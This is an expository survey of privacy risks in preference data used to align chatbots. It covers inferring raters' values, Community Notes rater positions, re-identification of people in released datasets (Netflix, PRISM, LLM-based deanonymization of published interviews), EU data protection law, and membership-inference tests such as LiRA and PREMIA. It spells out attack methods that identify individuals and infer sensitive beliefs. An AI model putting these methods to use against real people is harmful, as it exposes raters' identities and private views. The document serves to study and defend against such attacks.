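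About r × (1 + answers/users) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where r is the number of features. With five features, 10,000 users and 1,000 answers, that is 5.5 comparisons per user, compared with 5,000 if the data holder modeled each user separately. Including the logarithmic factors raises these figures to roughly 480 and 35,000. The guarantee covers only the average error across users, so the method can still fit some people badly.

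In Park and colleagues' algorithm, once the features of the answers are fixed, finding one person's weights is a separate problem with only r unknowns, and the only new data it requires are that person's own comparisons. The algorithm can therefore estimate weights, on the same features as everyone else's, for someone who joins after training or who never agreed to take part in it.

### Systems that learn from a handful of questions

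These theorems assume that people compare random pairs. A system that chooses its questions carefully can learn faster. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* with a method called UserAlign. It represents a user's taste as a list of weights and keeps track of every list consistent with the user's choices so far. Each new question asks the user to compare the current favorite with the answer that could beat it by the widest margin under any remaining list. The user's choice rules out every list that predicted the opposite.

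The researchers recruited 960 people for tests on food and images. In one test, participants used their own tastes to choose among 20 answers to questions such as what to cook for dinner. They preferred UserAlign's pick to the chatbot's default answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. When the researchers chose the pairs at random, the figures were 73.3% after five comparisons and 76.7% after ten. Participants preferred a randomly chosen answer to the default only 43.8% of the time.

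UserAlign used no data from other users and started afresh with each question, so it learned only what someone wanted for dinner. It also assumed that users made no errors in their choices, which Pădurean and colleagues consider realistic for short tasks in which people know what they want. People's opinions on moral questions may be less steady. A data holder who knew the value distribution could still use the same strategy, asking the questions on which the types differ most.

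Ordinary conversations reveal much less. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) represents each user's reward model as a weighted mix of two shared scoring functions and fits the weights to a few of that user's comparisons. The paper tests this on 1,287 PRISM participants, who had an average of six conversations each, half of them held out for testing. The personalized model predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model for everyone. Some other personalized methods did worse than the single model. On summaries of Reddit posts, where each person supplied at least 50 comparisons, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.6%.

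The model's accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was about 38%, which is worse than guessing. Some of that must be bad luck, because the researchers picked these users for the model's low accuracy on a short test. But a respectable average can still hide people whom the model predicts badly.

Cai and colleagues also tested their method on people who contributed nothing to the shared model. They trained the scoring functions on half of the users, then fitted weights for the other half from a few examples each. Accuracy on PRISM was 65.2% for the newcomers and 65.3% for the original users. Staying out of the training data made almost no difference to how well the model predicted someone's preferences, although in this case it did not predict anyone's individual tastes very well.

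### The stored vector is a sensitive record

Systems like these store a short list of weights, or vector, for each person. Someone who has a person's vector and the shared scoring functions can predict that person's choice between any two answers, even without a log of their actual choices. Suppose A and B are answers to a question about assisted dying, and one function scores A 2 points above B while the other scores it 1 point below. For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined gap is 1.1 points in favor of A, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 75% chance of choosing A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the chance is 40%.

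Deleting the original comparisons would not prevent these predictions. The vector can also remain usable after its original purpose ends, because the same two numbers apply to recipes, moral advice and political summaries. If it fits someone poorly, as it did for many PRISM users, it can imply views that the person does not hold. Vectors also make people easy to sort, since one quick calculation can find the thousand users most similar to a known activist without examining their choices.

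### Community Notes as a real case

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is a large-scale example of this kind of inference. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. To work out who disagrees with whom, it gives each rater a position on a line based only on their ratings. X publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit them.

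These are ratings of single notes, not comparisons, but the model resembles the ones above:

predicted rating = overall baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. For a rater at +0.8, the last term raises the predicted rating of a note at +0.5 by 0.4 and lowers that of a note at −0.5 by 0.4. The rater's position is thus a per-person vector with one entry, meant to record which side the rater is on.

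Outsiders can reconstruct these positions with little computing power. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings in about three hours on one graphics processor. They obtained positions for 1.07 million raters, who appear in the data only as codes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used a similar method to produce 200 numbers for each of 406,181 raters, to measure how alike the raters were. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, treated the algorithm's estimates as contributors' ideological positions to track polarization over time.

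There is good evidence that the line is political. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) separately estimated the politics of X accounts based on which members of parliament they followed. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Across 13 countries, the line closely matched each country's main political divide.

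Those results concern notes, and the evidence about raters is less direct. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.744 between contributors' positions and independent ratings of the political bias of the news outlets they cited. X supplies no information about contributors' politics, so checking the positions against what contributors say they believe requires asking them. Princeton University's *Part II*, a consent form for contributors, describes a study that matches volunteers' survey answers to their public ratings, which could provide such a check.

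A rater's position also helps predict their ratings on topics that played no part in estimating it. Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater two positions instead of one, and estimated them from notes on topics such as elections, guns and scams, leaving out all notes about COVID or Ukraine. They then used half of the ratings on each excluded topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half. Compared with ignoring raters' positions, using them reduced the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.27 for COVID notes and from 0.38 to 0.28 for Ukraine notes.

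As with the rater types, the labels for these positions are less certain than the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, but they inferred both labels from the topics of the notes and had no direct measure of anyone's ideology. Rotating the two axes together would leave every prediction unchanged. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) likewise describes the factors in this kind of model as non-identifiable.

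A few ratings reveal little about a person's values. The model pulls its estimates for people with few ratings toward zero, which has much the same effect as starting from a 10% chance and adjusting it as evidence accumulates. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that the system treats newcomers as ideologically neutral until they have submitted enough ratings. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, two political camps were clearly visible only among people with at least 50 ratings, a group of about 600,000.

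### Politics and background from ordinary choices

Community Notes raters often judge dozens of contested public claims. Most chatbot comparisons are less political, and few studies appear to have directly tested whether these comparisons reveal a person's politics or background. Related studies tend to do the reverse, using people's backgrounds to predict their judgments.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how offensive individual annotators would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model given only the text was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the annotator's demographics, including race, religion and political stance, reduced the error to 0.79, and also adding their answers to a survey about online experiences reduced it to 0.69. If background helps predict ratings, ratings must contain some information about background, but these figures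 do not show how accurately anyone could infer it.

Choices that are each weakly linked to a person's values can together be strong evidence of them. Suppose two parties are of equal size, and on each question members of one pick A 60% of the time and members of the other 40%. Guessing someone's party from one choice would be right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of their choices would be right 75% of the time with 11 questions, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. These accuracies depend on each question providing new evidence. The 36 comparisons from a single ranking of nine answers would provide much less evidence than 36 separate questions, because they all concern one prompt.

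The links may also change from one dataset to another. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) measured which annotators language models tended to agree with. The models were less likely to agree with white annotators in one dataset and more likely to in another. This evidence is only indirect, since it concerns agreement with a model, but it suggests that a rule for guessing race from labels could fail, or even be backwards, on new data.

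Average accuracy can also understate the risk to particular groups. Kabir and colleagues varied how strongly marital status correlated with income for men and for women in a census dataset, then tried to infer marital status from a model that predicted income. The attack worked better on whichever group had the stronger correlation. They also showed that an attacker can find the most exposed groups without seeing the training data, by changing the sensitive attribute in a query and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. If preference data behave the same way, an attacker could ignore the many raters whose choices reveal little and target a community whose members answer alike.

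## Identifying people in released preference data

Publishers of preference data often replace raters' names with codes but keep each rater's comparisons linked. A few of a rater's choices may fit only one record in the dataset, so anyone who knows those choices from another source can find the record and see the rater's other choices.

Suppose the nurse who compared answers for pay once told a colleague about three of the prompts and which answers she picked. He downloads the dataset and finds only one record that matches. He now knows her other choices, including those on assisted dying. If the publisher had deleted the codes and shuffled the comparisons, he would have found only the three choices he already knew about.

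### How many answers single out one person

If a million people answer yes/no questions that each split them evenly, and no answer helps predict another, then each answer halves the number of people who fit. Twenty answers allow 2²⁰ patterns, or 1,048,576, slightly more than the number of people. But some patterns will occur several times and others not at all, so the chance that nobody else shares a given person's pattern is only about 39%. It rises to 94% with 24 answers and to more than 99% with 27.

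When most people answer a question the same way, the few who answer differently are much easier to identify. An answer that a share p of people give carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 20 bits narrow a million people down to about one. On a question that splits 90 to 10, the common answer carries 0.15 bits and the rare answer carries 3.3. If the answers are unrelated, six rare ones fit only one person in a million, while 20 common ones fit about 122,000.

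Real opinions tend to be correlated, which makes most people harder to single out. Suppose the million people belong to two camps of equal size. On every question, members of one camp pick A 90% of the time and members of the other pick it 10% of the time. Each question still splits the population evenly, but once a few answers have revealed someone's camp, another answer typical of that camp adds little information. After 20 questions, a person who always sided with their camp shares a pattern with about 61,000 others. Someone who went against their camp twice, which is the average, shares one with about 750, and someone who did so six times is probably unique. On average, about 41 of these answers carry as much information as 20 unrelated ones.

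### The Netflix ratings

The best-known demonstration used film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to predict ratings. It replaced names with codes but kept the date of each rating. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

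Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that people can be identified in a released dataset of film ratings. Their method starts with a few films a person is known to have rated, along with rough ratings and dates. It then scores every record in the dataset by how closely it matches these clues. Films with fewer ratings count for more, because each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.

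The record with the highest score could belong to a stranger, since Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records. The method therefore reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. To test this rule, the researchers deleted the target's record and searched again. With enough clues, the method usually reported no match.

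Very few ratings were enough to single out a record:

| What the searcher knows | Share of subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, for films outside the 500 most rated, with no dates | 84% |

Identifying one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. Two dated ratings singled out 68% of subscribers, and for the other 32% they narrowed the search to roughly eight candidates, leaving only about 3 bits missing.

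So little information is enough to identify someone because each person has rated only a tiny part of the catalog. Most subscribers had no close match in the dataset, even when compared only by which films they had rated. Obscure films were also common in people's histories, and 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular. But the information from each film does not simply add up because, as Narayanan and Shmatikov warn, the same people tend to watch the same films. This is another example of the problem of correlated answers.

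The researchers tested the method on real people using the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), some of whom might also have been Netflix subscribers. Two of them matched Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best record. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the researchers presented them as a proof of concept, not as an estimate of how many people were at risk. One of the matched records included ratings of political documentaries and films about Jesus that the user had not posted publicly, and the researchers used these ratings to draw conclusions about his politics and religion.

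Netflix had said that it altered some of the data. When the researchers checked two acquaintances' records against their real histories, at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier changes would have protected subscribers better but damaged the correlations that contestants needed to make predictions.

### What preference datasets publish about raters

PRISM, a research dataset designed to capture disagreement over values, is among the most revealing about its raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the survey platform Prolific and asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots, including two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Participants scored up to four answers to their opening prompt and two answers in each later round. Counting every pair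 of scores as a comparison gives up to about 45 comparisons per person.

A code links all of a participant's scores to a profile that includes age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status, employment, and countries of birth and residence. Participants also described their values in their own words and wrote feedback averaging 29 words on each conversation. The researchers obtained informed consent, let people decline any demographic question, and told them not to include names, addresses or email addresses in the description of their values.

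A participant's profile may identify them even without their choices. Kirk and colleagues aimed for at least 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, which leaves at most 900 for the other 33 national samples, or about 27 per country. A sample that small may include only one divorced Buddhist in her sixties, and an acquaintance who knew that she had taken part could identify her from those details alone.

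Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by about 3,200 people in five countries, or roughly 60 each. It also includes a code and demographic details for each rater, and some raters explained their choices in writing. In 2025, OpenAI released public input from about 1,000 people on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to contested prompts, and each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons. The dataset also includes their demographics and written reasons.

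Chatbot Arena gathers much less about each voter. Its 2023 release contained 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses, an average of 2.5 each. It included no demographics, but it had a code for each user, the time of each vote and the full conversations. The publishers tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, but people use Arena to discuss whatever is on their minds, and what they write can help identify them even if it names no one.

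A worker's ID code can itself reveal who they are. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, assigns each worker a permanent 14-character ID. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 finding that Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account elsewhere on its site. Searching the web for the ID could therefore turn up product reviews the worker had written, and sometimes their identity. Some researchers had published these IDs, apparently unaware of the problem.

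Shmueli and colleagues recommend replacing worker IDs with new codes that nobody can convert back. Random codes work, but if the codes were computed from the IDs with a fixed public formula, anyone with a list of worker IDs could run the same formula and compare the results. A publisher should also draw new codes for every dataset, because a code that appears in two releases links the worker's two records, and each may contain details that the other lacks.

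### Language models and published interviews

The Netflix method required tabular data and people skilled enough to design the method. Language models that can search the web have made it possible to identify people from ordinary text. Much of the evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

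Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to look for publications that 24 interviewed scientists had mentioned. She judged that it had found the right ones for six. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while others only narrowed the search to a paper's authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Their system named 11, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also counted six identifications among the scientists, but could not tell whether they were the same six people Li had found.

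The success rates look high partly because Li selected promising transcripts, as did Lermen and colleagues. Six identifications are 25% of the 24 selected transcripts but about 5% of all 125 scientists. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. That rules out one-off guesses, but a model could make the same mistake three times. No public list shows who the interviewees were, so all the counts depend on the researchers' own checks.

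To measure accuracy, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models did so in 15% to 28% of cases without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. These people had chosen to be public, so the figures do not apply to the average rater. On average, the systems confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's research topics are distinctive and easy to find online.

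Removing names from the text gave little protection. Wen and Li used software to mask the names of people, places and organizations in 143 interviews that at least one system had already identified, and at least one system still identified 85.3% of them. A job description, a project and a date can together identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it also makes the dataset less useful for research.

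A failed attempt to identify someone can also cause harm. When the right name appeared in a system's search results but the system gave a different answer, that answer was another specific person 82% of the time. Someone who had never given an interview could therefore be blamed for remarks about their colleagues.

Li and Anthropic also disagree about what the company had promised participants. Li told the company about her results the day after the release and suggested that it take the data down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let it publish their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Li points out that the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nobody would attribute their remarks to them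 personally. These participants may not have expected that strangers could identify them.

None of these studies tried to identify people in a preference dataset, and the interviews contained more clues to identity than most preference data. The artificial interviews, which closely resembled the real ones, contained about 800 words from each person, mostly about work. PRISM participants wrote about 175 words of feedback across six conversations, in addition to their prompts and the description of their values. People's moral views are also less likely than their publications to appear in a public index.

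Chatbot prompts are a closer comparison to preference data. Ko and colleagues took 30 revealing conversations from ChatGPT logs that their own group managed, masked the names and email addresses, and gave all the conversations to a model with web access. The model correctly named one member of the group, which had at most 12 possible users. It did so by combining a rough location, a research topic and the timing of certain events, since no single conversation identified the person. User codes in a public dataset make the same kind of combination possible.

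### When only the choices are public

A publisher could release only the raters' choices, without anything they wrote. There appears to be no published attempt to identify people from comparisons of chatbot answers alone, so the nearest evidence still comes from film ratings.

Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment with language models, giving them only ratings and dates. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave the models a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors of up to one star in the ratings and 21 days in the dates. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the 2008 method were both right about 99% of the time. The models had received only general instructions in plain language, so the bigger change may be that the attack no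 longer requires an expert. However, a pool of 1,000 is far easier to search than the full dataset of 480,189 subscribers.

Larger pools do not necessarily offer much protection, though. When Lermen and colleagues used text to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, their system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, with 90% of its guesses correct in both cases. In another text-based test, they matched people's posts in different film forums on Reddit, and the system found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

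Hiding what the choices were about may not help either. Some companies share embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of the text. Beková and Alves (2026) tested this with film ratings in *Encoded but Exposed*. An attacker who knew a few of a person's ratings could often find that person's record even when the dataset contained only embeddings of the film descriptions. Rewriting the descriptions without names or titles before converting them prevented much of this when the attacker had only film titles, but not when they had descriptions from another source. A dataset that replaced prompts and answers with embeddings might have the same weakness.

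Bare comparisons are probably safer to release than film ratings. Many people discuss films in public under their own names, but hardly anyone posts a list of the chatbot answers they preferred, so an attacker has much less to match against. There is also less data on each person in PRISM, where raters gave several times fewer ratings than the average of 209 per Netflix subscriber. Raters can also be inconsistent, so a choice that someone remembers or repeats may differ from the one in the dataset.

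The risk also depends on who wrote the prompts. If many raters judge the same answers, as in OpenAI's public-input data, an attacker needs to know enough of someone's choices to tell them apart from everyone else. The calculation for a million people gives a rough idea of how many choices that takes. In PRISM and Arena, people wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two raters compared the same answers. If the text is public, knowing a single prompt could be enough to find someone's record. Without the text, the data shows only whether a rater chose the first or second answer to an unknown question, which is nearly useless to an attacker and to most researchers.

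People who already know something about the work, such as a manager, a colleague or another participant, are probably best placed to identify a rater from choices alone. They may know which prompts the rater judged and when, which can narrow the search as effectively as a list of obscure films.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identifiable, even if their name does not appear. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the methods that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and the technology available. Replacing names with codes therefore does not automatically exempt a dataset from the GDPR. Cheap searches by language models could also make the GDPR apply to some datasets that once seemed anonymous, because people are more likely to use a method that costs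 a few dollars than one that takes an expert several weeks.

The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal sensitive facts such as a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Organizations may not process such data without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in August 2022 that this protection also covers data from which someone could infer such facts. The case concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, and readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from that name.

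By the same reasoning, a series of choices about abortion or assisted dying could count as sensitive data even if nobody asked the rater about religion. But a partner's name is much stronger evidence than one choice between two chatbot answers. The judgment did not settle how reliable an inference has to be, or how the rule applies to a record that points to a belief only when combined with statistics about other people.

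A second case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned opinions labelled with codes instead of names. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, invited comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, each with a code that only the Board could connect to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, objected that the Board had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

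In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. It also ruled that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. The Board's duty to inform people, however, depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it had their names. The case fell under separate rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

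A choice between two answers expresses a brief opinion, so a developer that can link its codes to raters' names should probably treat the choices as personal data and tell raters who will receive them. It is less clear whether the choices are also personal data for someone who downloads the dataset. The Board sent its comments to one known firm, whereas a public release also reaches people who know some of the raters or have other data to match against the dataset.

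In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The package also included a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to remove them. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court had and would weaken protection. The changes can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agree on a text.

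## Testing whether someone's comparisons trained a model

Many developers never release the comparisons they collect, so outsiders have only the finished model. They can still use membership inference to try to tell whether a given record or a given person's data helped train it. This can work because training usually changes a model's output more for examples in the training data than for similar examples outside it.

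### What someone could test for

Suppose the nurse who compared answers for pay saw two answers about assisted dying and preferred answer A, which stressed the patient's right to choose, to answer B. Someone who can query the developer's model might want to know whether the developer trained it on that prompt and pair of answers, which answer the rater preferred, or whether the nurse contributed any comparisons.

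Settling one of these questions may not help with the others. Many raters judged the same answers in OpenAI's public-input data, so evidence that a particular pair was in the training data would not identify any one of them. It would reveal more if the nurse had written the prompt herself. A correct guess about the preferred answer may involve no leak either, since a model can learn from other people's comparisons that most raters prefer A. The guessing test in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the trained model with one that has never seen the raters' choices. Other examples of the nurse's choices or writing may be enough to find out whether she took part, without knowing any comparison she contributed.

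### The likelihood-ratio test

A simple test would check how probable the model considers the recorded choice. But if nearly everyone prefers A, any good reward model will give that choice a high probability, whether or not it trained on the nurse's comparison. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, allows for this by estimating what the model's output would be in each case. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe how it works. The attacker needs data similar to the developer's and a rough idea of the training method, and then proceeds as follows:

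1. Train many reference models on samples of the similar data, some with the record in question and some without it.
2. Find the probability p that each reference model gives to the recorded outcome, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
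4. Calculate the same value for the developer's model. The height of the "with" curve at that point, divided by the height of the "without" curve, is the likelihood ratio.
5. Call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which the attacker sets to keep false alarms rare.

Researchers developed LiRA for classifiers, such as models that label images, but it suits reward models well. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log(p/(1 − p)) is the gap between the scores of the two answers. Suppose this gap averages 2 in reference models trained on the nurse's comparison and 1 in those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the developer's reward model has a gap of 2.2, that gap is about 16 times as likely if the comparison was in the training data as if it wasn't.

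The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Jebreel and colleagues assume an attacker who can train 256 reference models. A less demanding version trains only models without the record and measures how unusual the developer's model would be among them. With large language models, researchers often use only one reference model, typically the one the developer started from.

Researchers usually report a test's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The other common measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test flags at a threshold that flags only, say, 0.1% of non-members. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*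 (2025) favors the second measure because it focuses on the members an attacker can identify with confidence. The paper also links this measure to the GDPR's standard of what someone is reasonably likely to be able to do.

A test can have a high AUC but still identify few members at a low false-positive rate. If every comparison behaved like the nurse's, the AUC would be 0.92. But a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require a gap of at least 2.55, and only 14% of members would reach it. The nurse's comparison has a gap of 2.2, so it would fall below that threshold.

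### PREMIA

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, developed a membership test for preference data called PREMIA. Earlier tests looked at one text at a time, whereas PREMIA can use both answers in a comparison. It needs the trained language model and one reference model, usually the version from just before preference training. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the score is

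[P(A) in trained model / P(A) in reference model] − [P(B) in trained model / P(B) in reference model]

If training tripled the probability of A and halved that of B, the score would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. An attacker who mistook B for the preferred answer would get −2.5. The test therefore assumes the attacker already knows which answer the rater preferred, and a high score is evidence about the text and the choice together.

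Feng and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tried the test on models ranging from the small GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They trained some with direct preference optimization and others through a reward model, using a common reinforcement learning procedure called proximal policy optimization (PPO). One dataset consisted of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer was the one with more votes. The other was based on film reviews from IMDb, where the preferred text was the more positive one. The AUCs for whole pairs were:

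| Model | Stack Exchange, direct | Stack Exchange, reward model | IMDb, direct | IMDb, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, the test worked much better when it used both answers instead of one. For Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimization, the AUC was 0.80 using only the preferred answer and 0.76 using only the rejected one. Older tests applied to the preferred answer reached only 0.54 to 0.60. The attacker also did not need the exact starting model. The AUC for pairs was still 0.86 to 0.88 when the reference was a different model from the OpenLLaMA family.

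On the film reviews, the test barely worked against the larger models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. After training on a fifth of the data, Mistral could distinguish the preferred text from the rejected one more than 90% of the time, so it could do the task without learning much about individual pairs. If they are right, choices that are hard to predict may leave a stronger trace in the model. That would put raters with unusual views on contested questions at greater risk, but neither dataset can show this because neither contains one person's own choices. Stack Exchange votes combine many people's opinions, and the film-review preferences are based on positive sentiment, which is a property of the text.

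### Does direct preference optimization leak more?

Feng and colleagues argue that we should expect the difference between the two training methods. Direct preference optimization adjusts the probabilities of the exact answers in the dataset. When a developer uses a reward model instead, the language model is trained on answers it generates itself, and the comparisons affect it only through the reward model's scores. The language model should therefore retain less information about any particular comparison.

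They also give a mathematical argument that direct preference optimization overfits, meaning that it fits the training data better than it fits new data. They compare upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. The limit is tighter for direct preference optimization on the training data and for PPO on new data. This suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it, because the method with the tighter limit can still have the larger error. The argument also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which both methods use in practice and which restrains overfitting.

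The experiments are also confounded by learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Feng and colleagues set it about nine times as high for direct preference optimization as for PPO. The same rate can have different effects in the two procedures, so the ninefold difference doesn't measure how unfair the comparison was. But direct preference optimization might have leaked less at a lower rate, and we can't tell from these results how much of the gap between 0.93 and 0.52 comes from the method itself. PPO's low figure wasn't simply the result of learning less, since the PPO version of Mistral got a higher average score from the reward model than the direct version did.

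*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) introduces a stronger test, LiRA-J, which adapts the likelihood-ratio attack to preference data, and uses it to compare the most common training methods across a range of datasets and models. Its abstract reports privacy risks and patterns of vulnerability, and lists regularization (techniques that limit overfitting) among the factors studied. The abstract contains no figures and does not rank the methods, so it supports the general concern about preference data but doesn't confirm that direct preference optimization is riskier.

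Evidence from a realistic training run appears to point the other way. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data are public. They chose members and non-members with closely matched wording, so that a test could not succeed just by detecting differences between the two sets of texts. For text from the direct preference optimization stage, the AUC averaged 0.50, the same as guessing. Even the best method reached only 0.68 across all stages of training. When the researchers instead picked members at random, without matching the wording, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in either direction.

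The result is reassuring about tests that need little computation, but it does not contradict PREMIA. Shi and colleagues' methods examined single texts and did not compare the final model with the version from before preference training, a comparison central to PREMIA's score. OLMo 2's preference data also came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that graded the answers, so it contained no human choices to expose. Weak tests can also miss training data that stronger tests detect. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA, which uses many reference models, can succeed on pre-trained language models, where simpler methods have often struggled.

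### Memorized text

A model that reproduces its training data reveals the content of that data as well as the fact that it was used in training. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, studied this at Google DeepMind using Python programs that another model had written for the study. They gave a trained model the beginning of a program and checked whether it produced the original continuation, allowing for differences of up to about 10%. They counted an example as memorized only if a control model that had never seen it failed to do the same. Without this control, code that is easy to guess could be mistaken for memorized code.

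When the researchers trained a language model directly on the programs, it memorized 17.6% of them. When they used the programs to train a reward model, and then trained a language model against that reward model, the language model memorized 0.9%. They also trained two Gemma models with identity preference optimization, which is closely related to direct preference optimization, and these memorized 18.2% and 19.5%. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' ranking, but the researchers used a Gemini model for the reward-model method, so the gap may partly reflect the different models.

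The difference was also much smaller on another set of programs, where the text of interest was a file path. Memorization was 0.6% with the direct method and 0% with the reward-model method. So the risk depends on the data as well as the method, as it did in the PREMIA experiments.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shows a similar pattern. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. Training on worked solutions left a far stronger trace of which problems were in the training data. The paper attributes the difference to the reward, which never refers to the worked solution and so gives the model little opportunity to memorize it.

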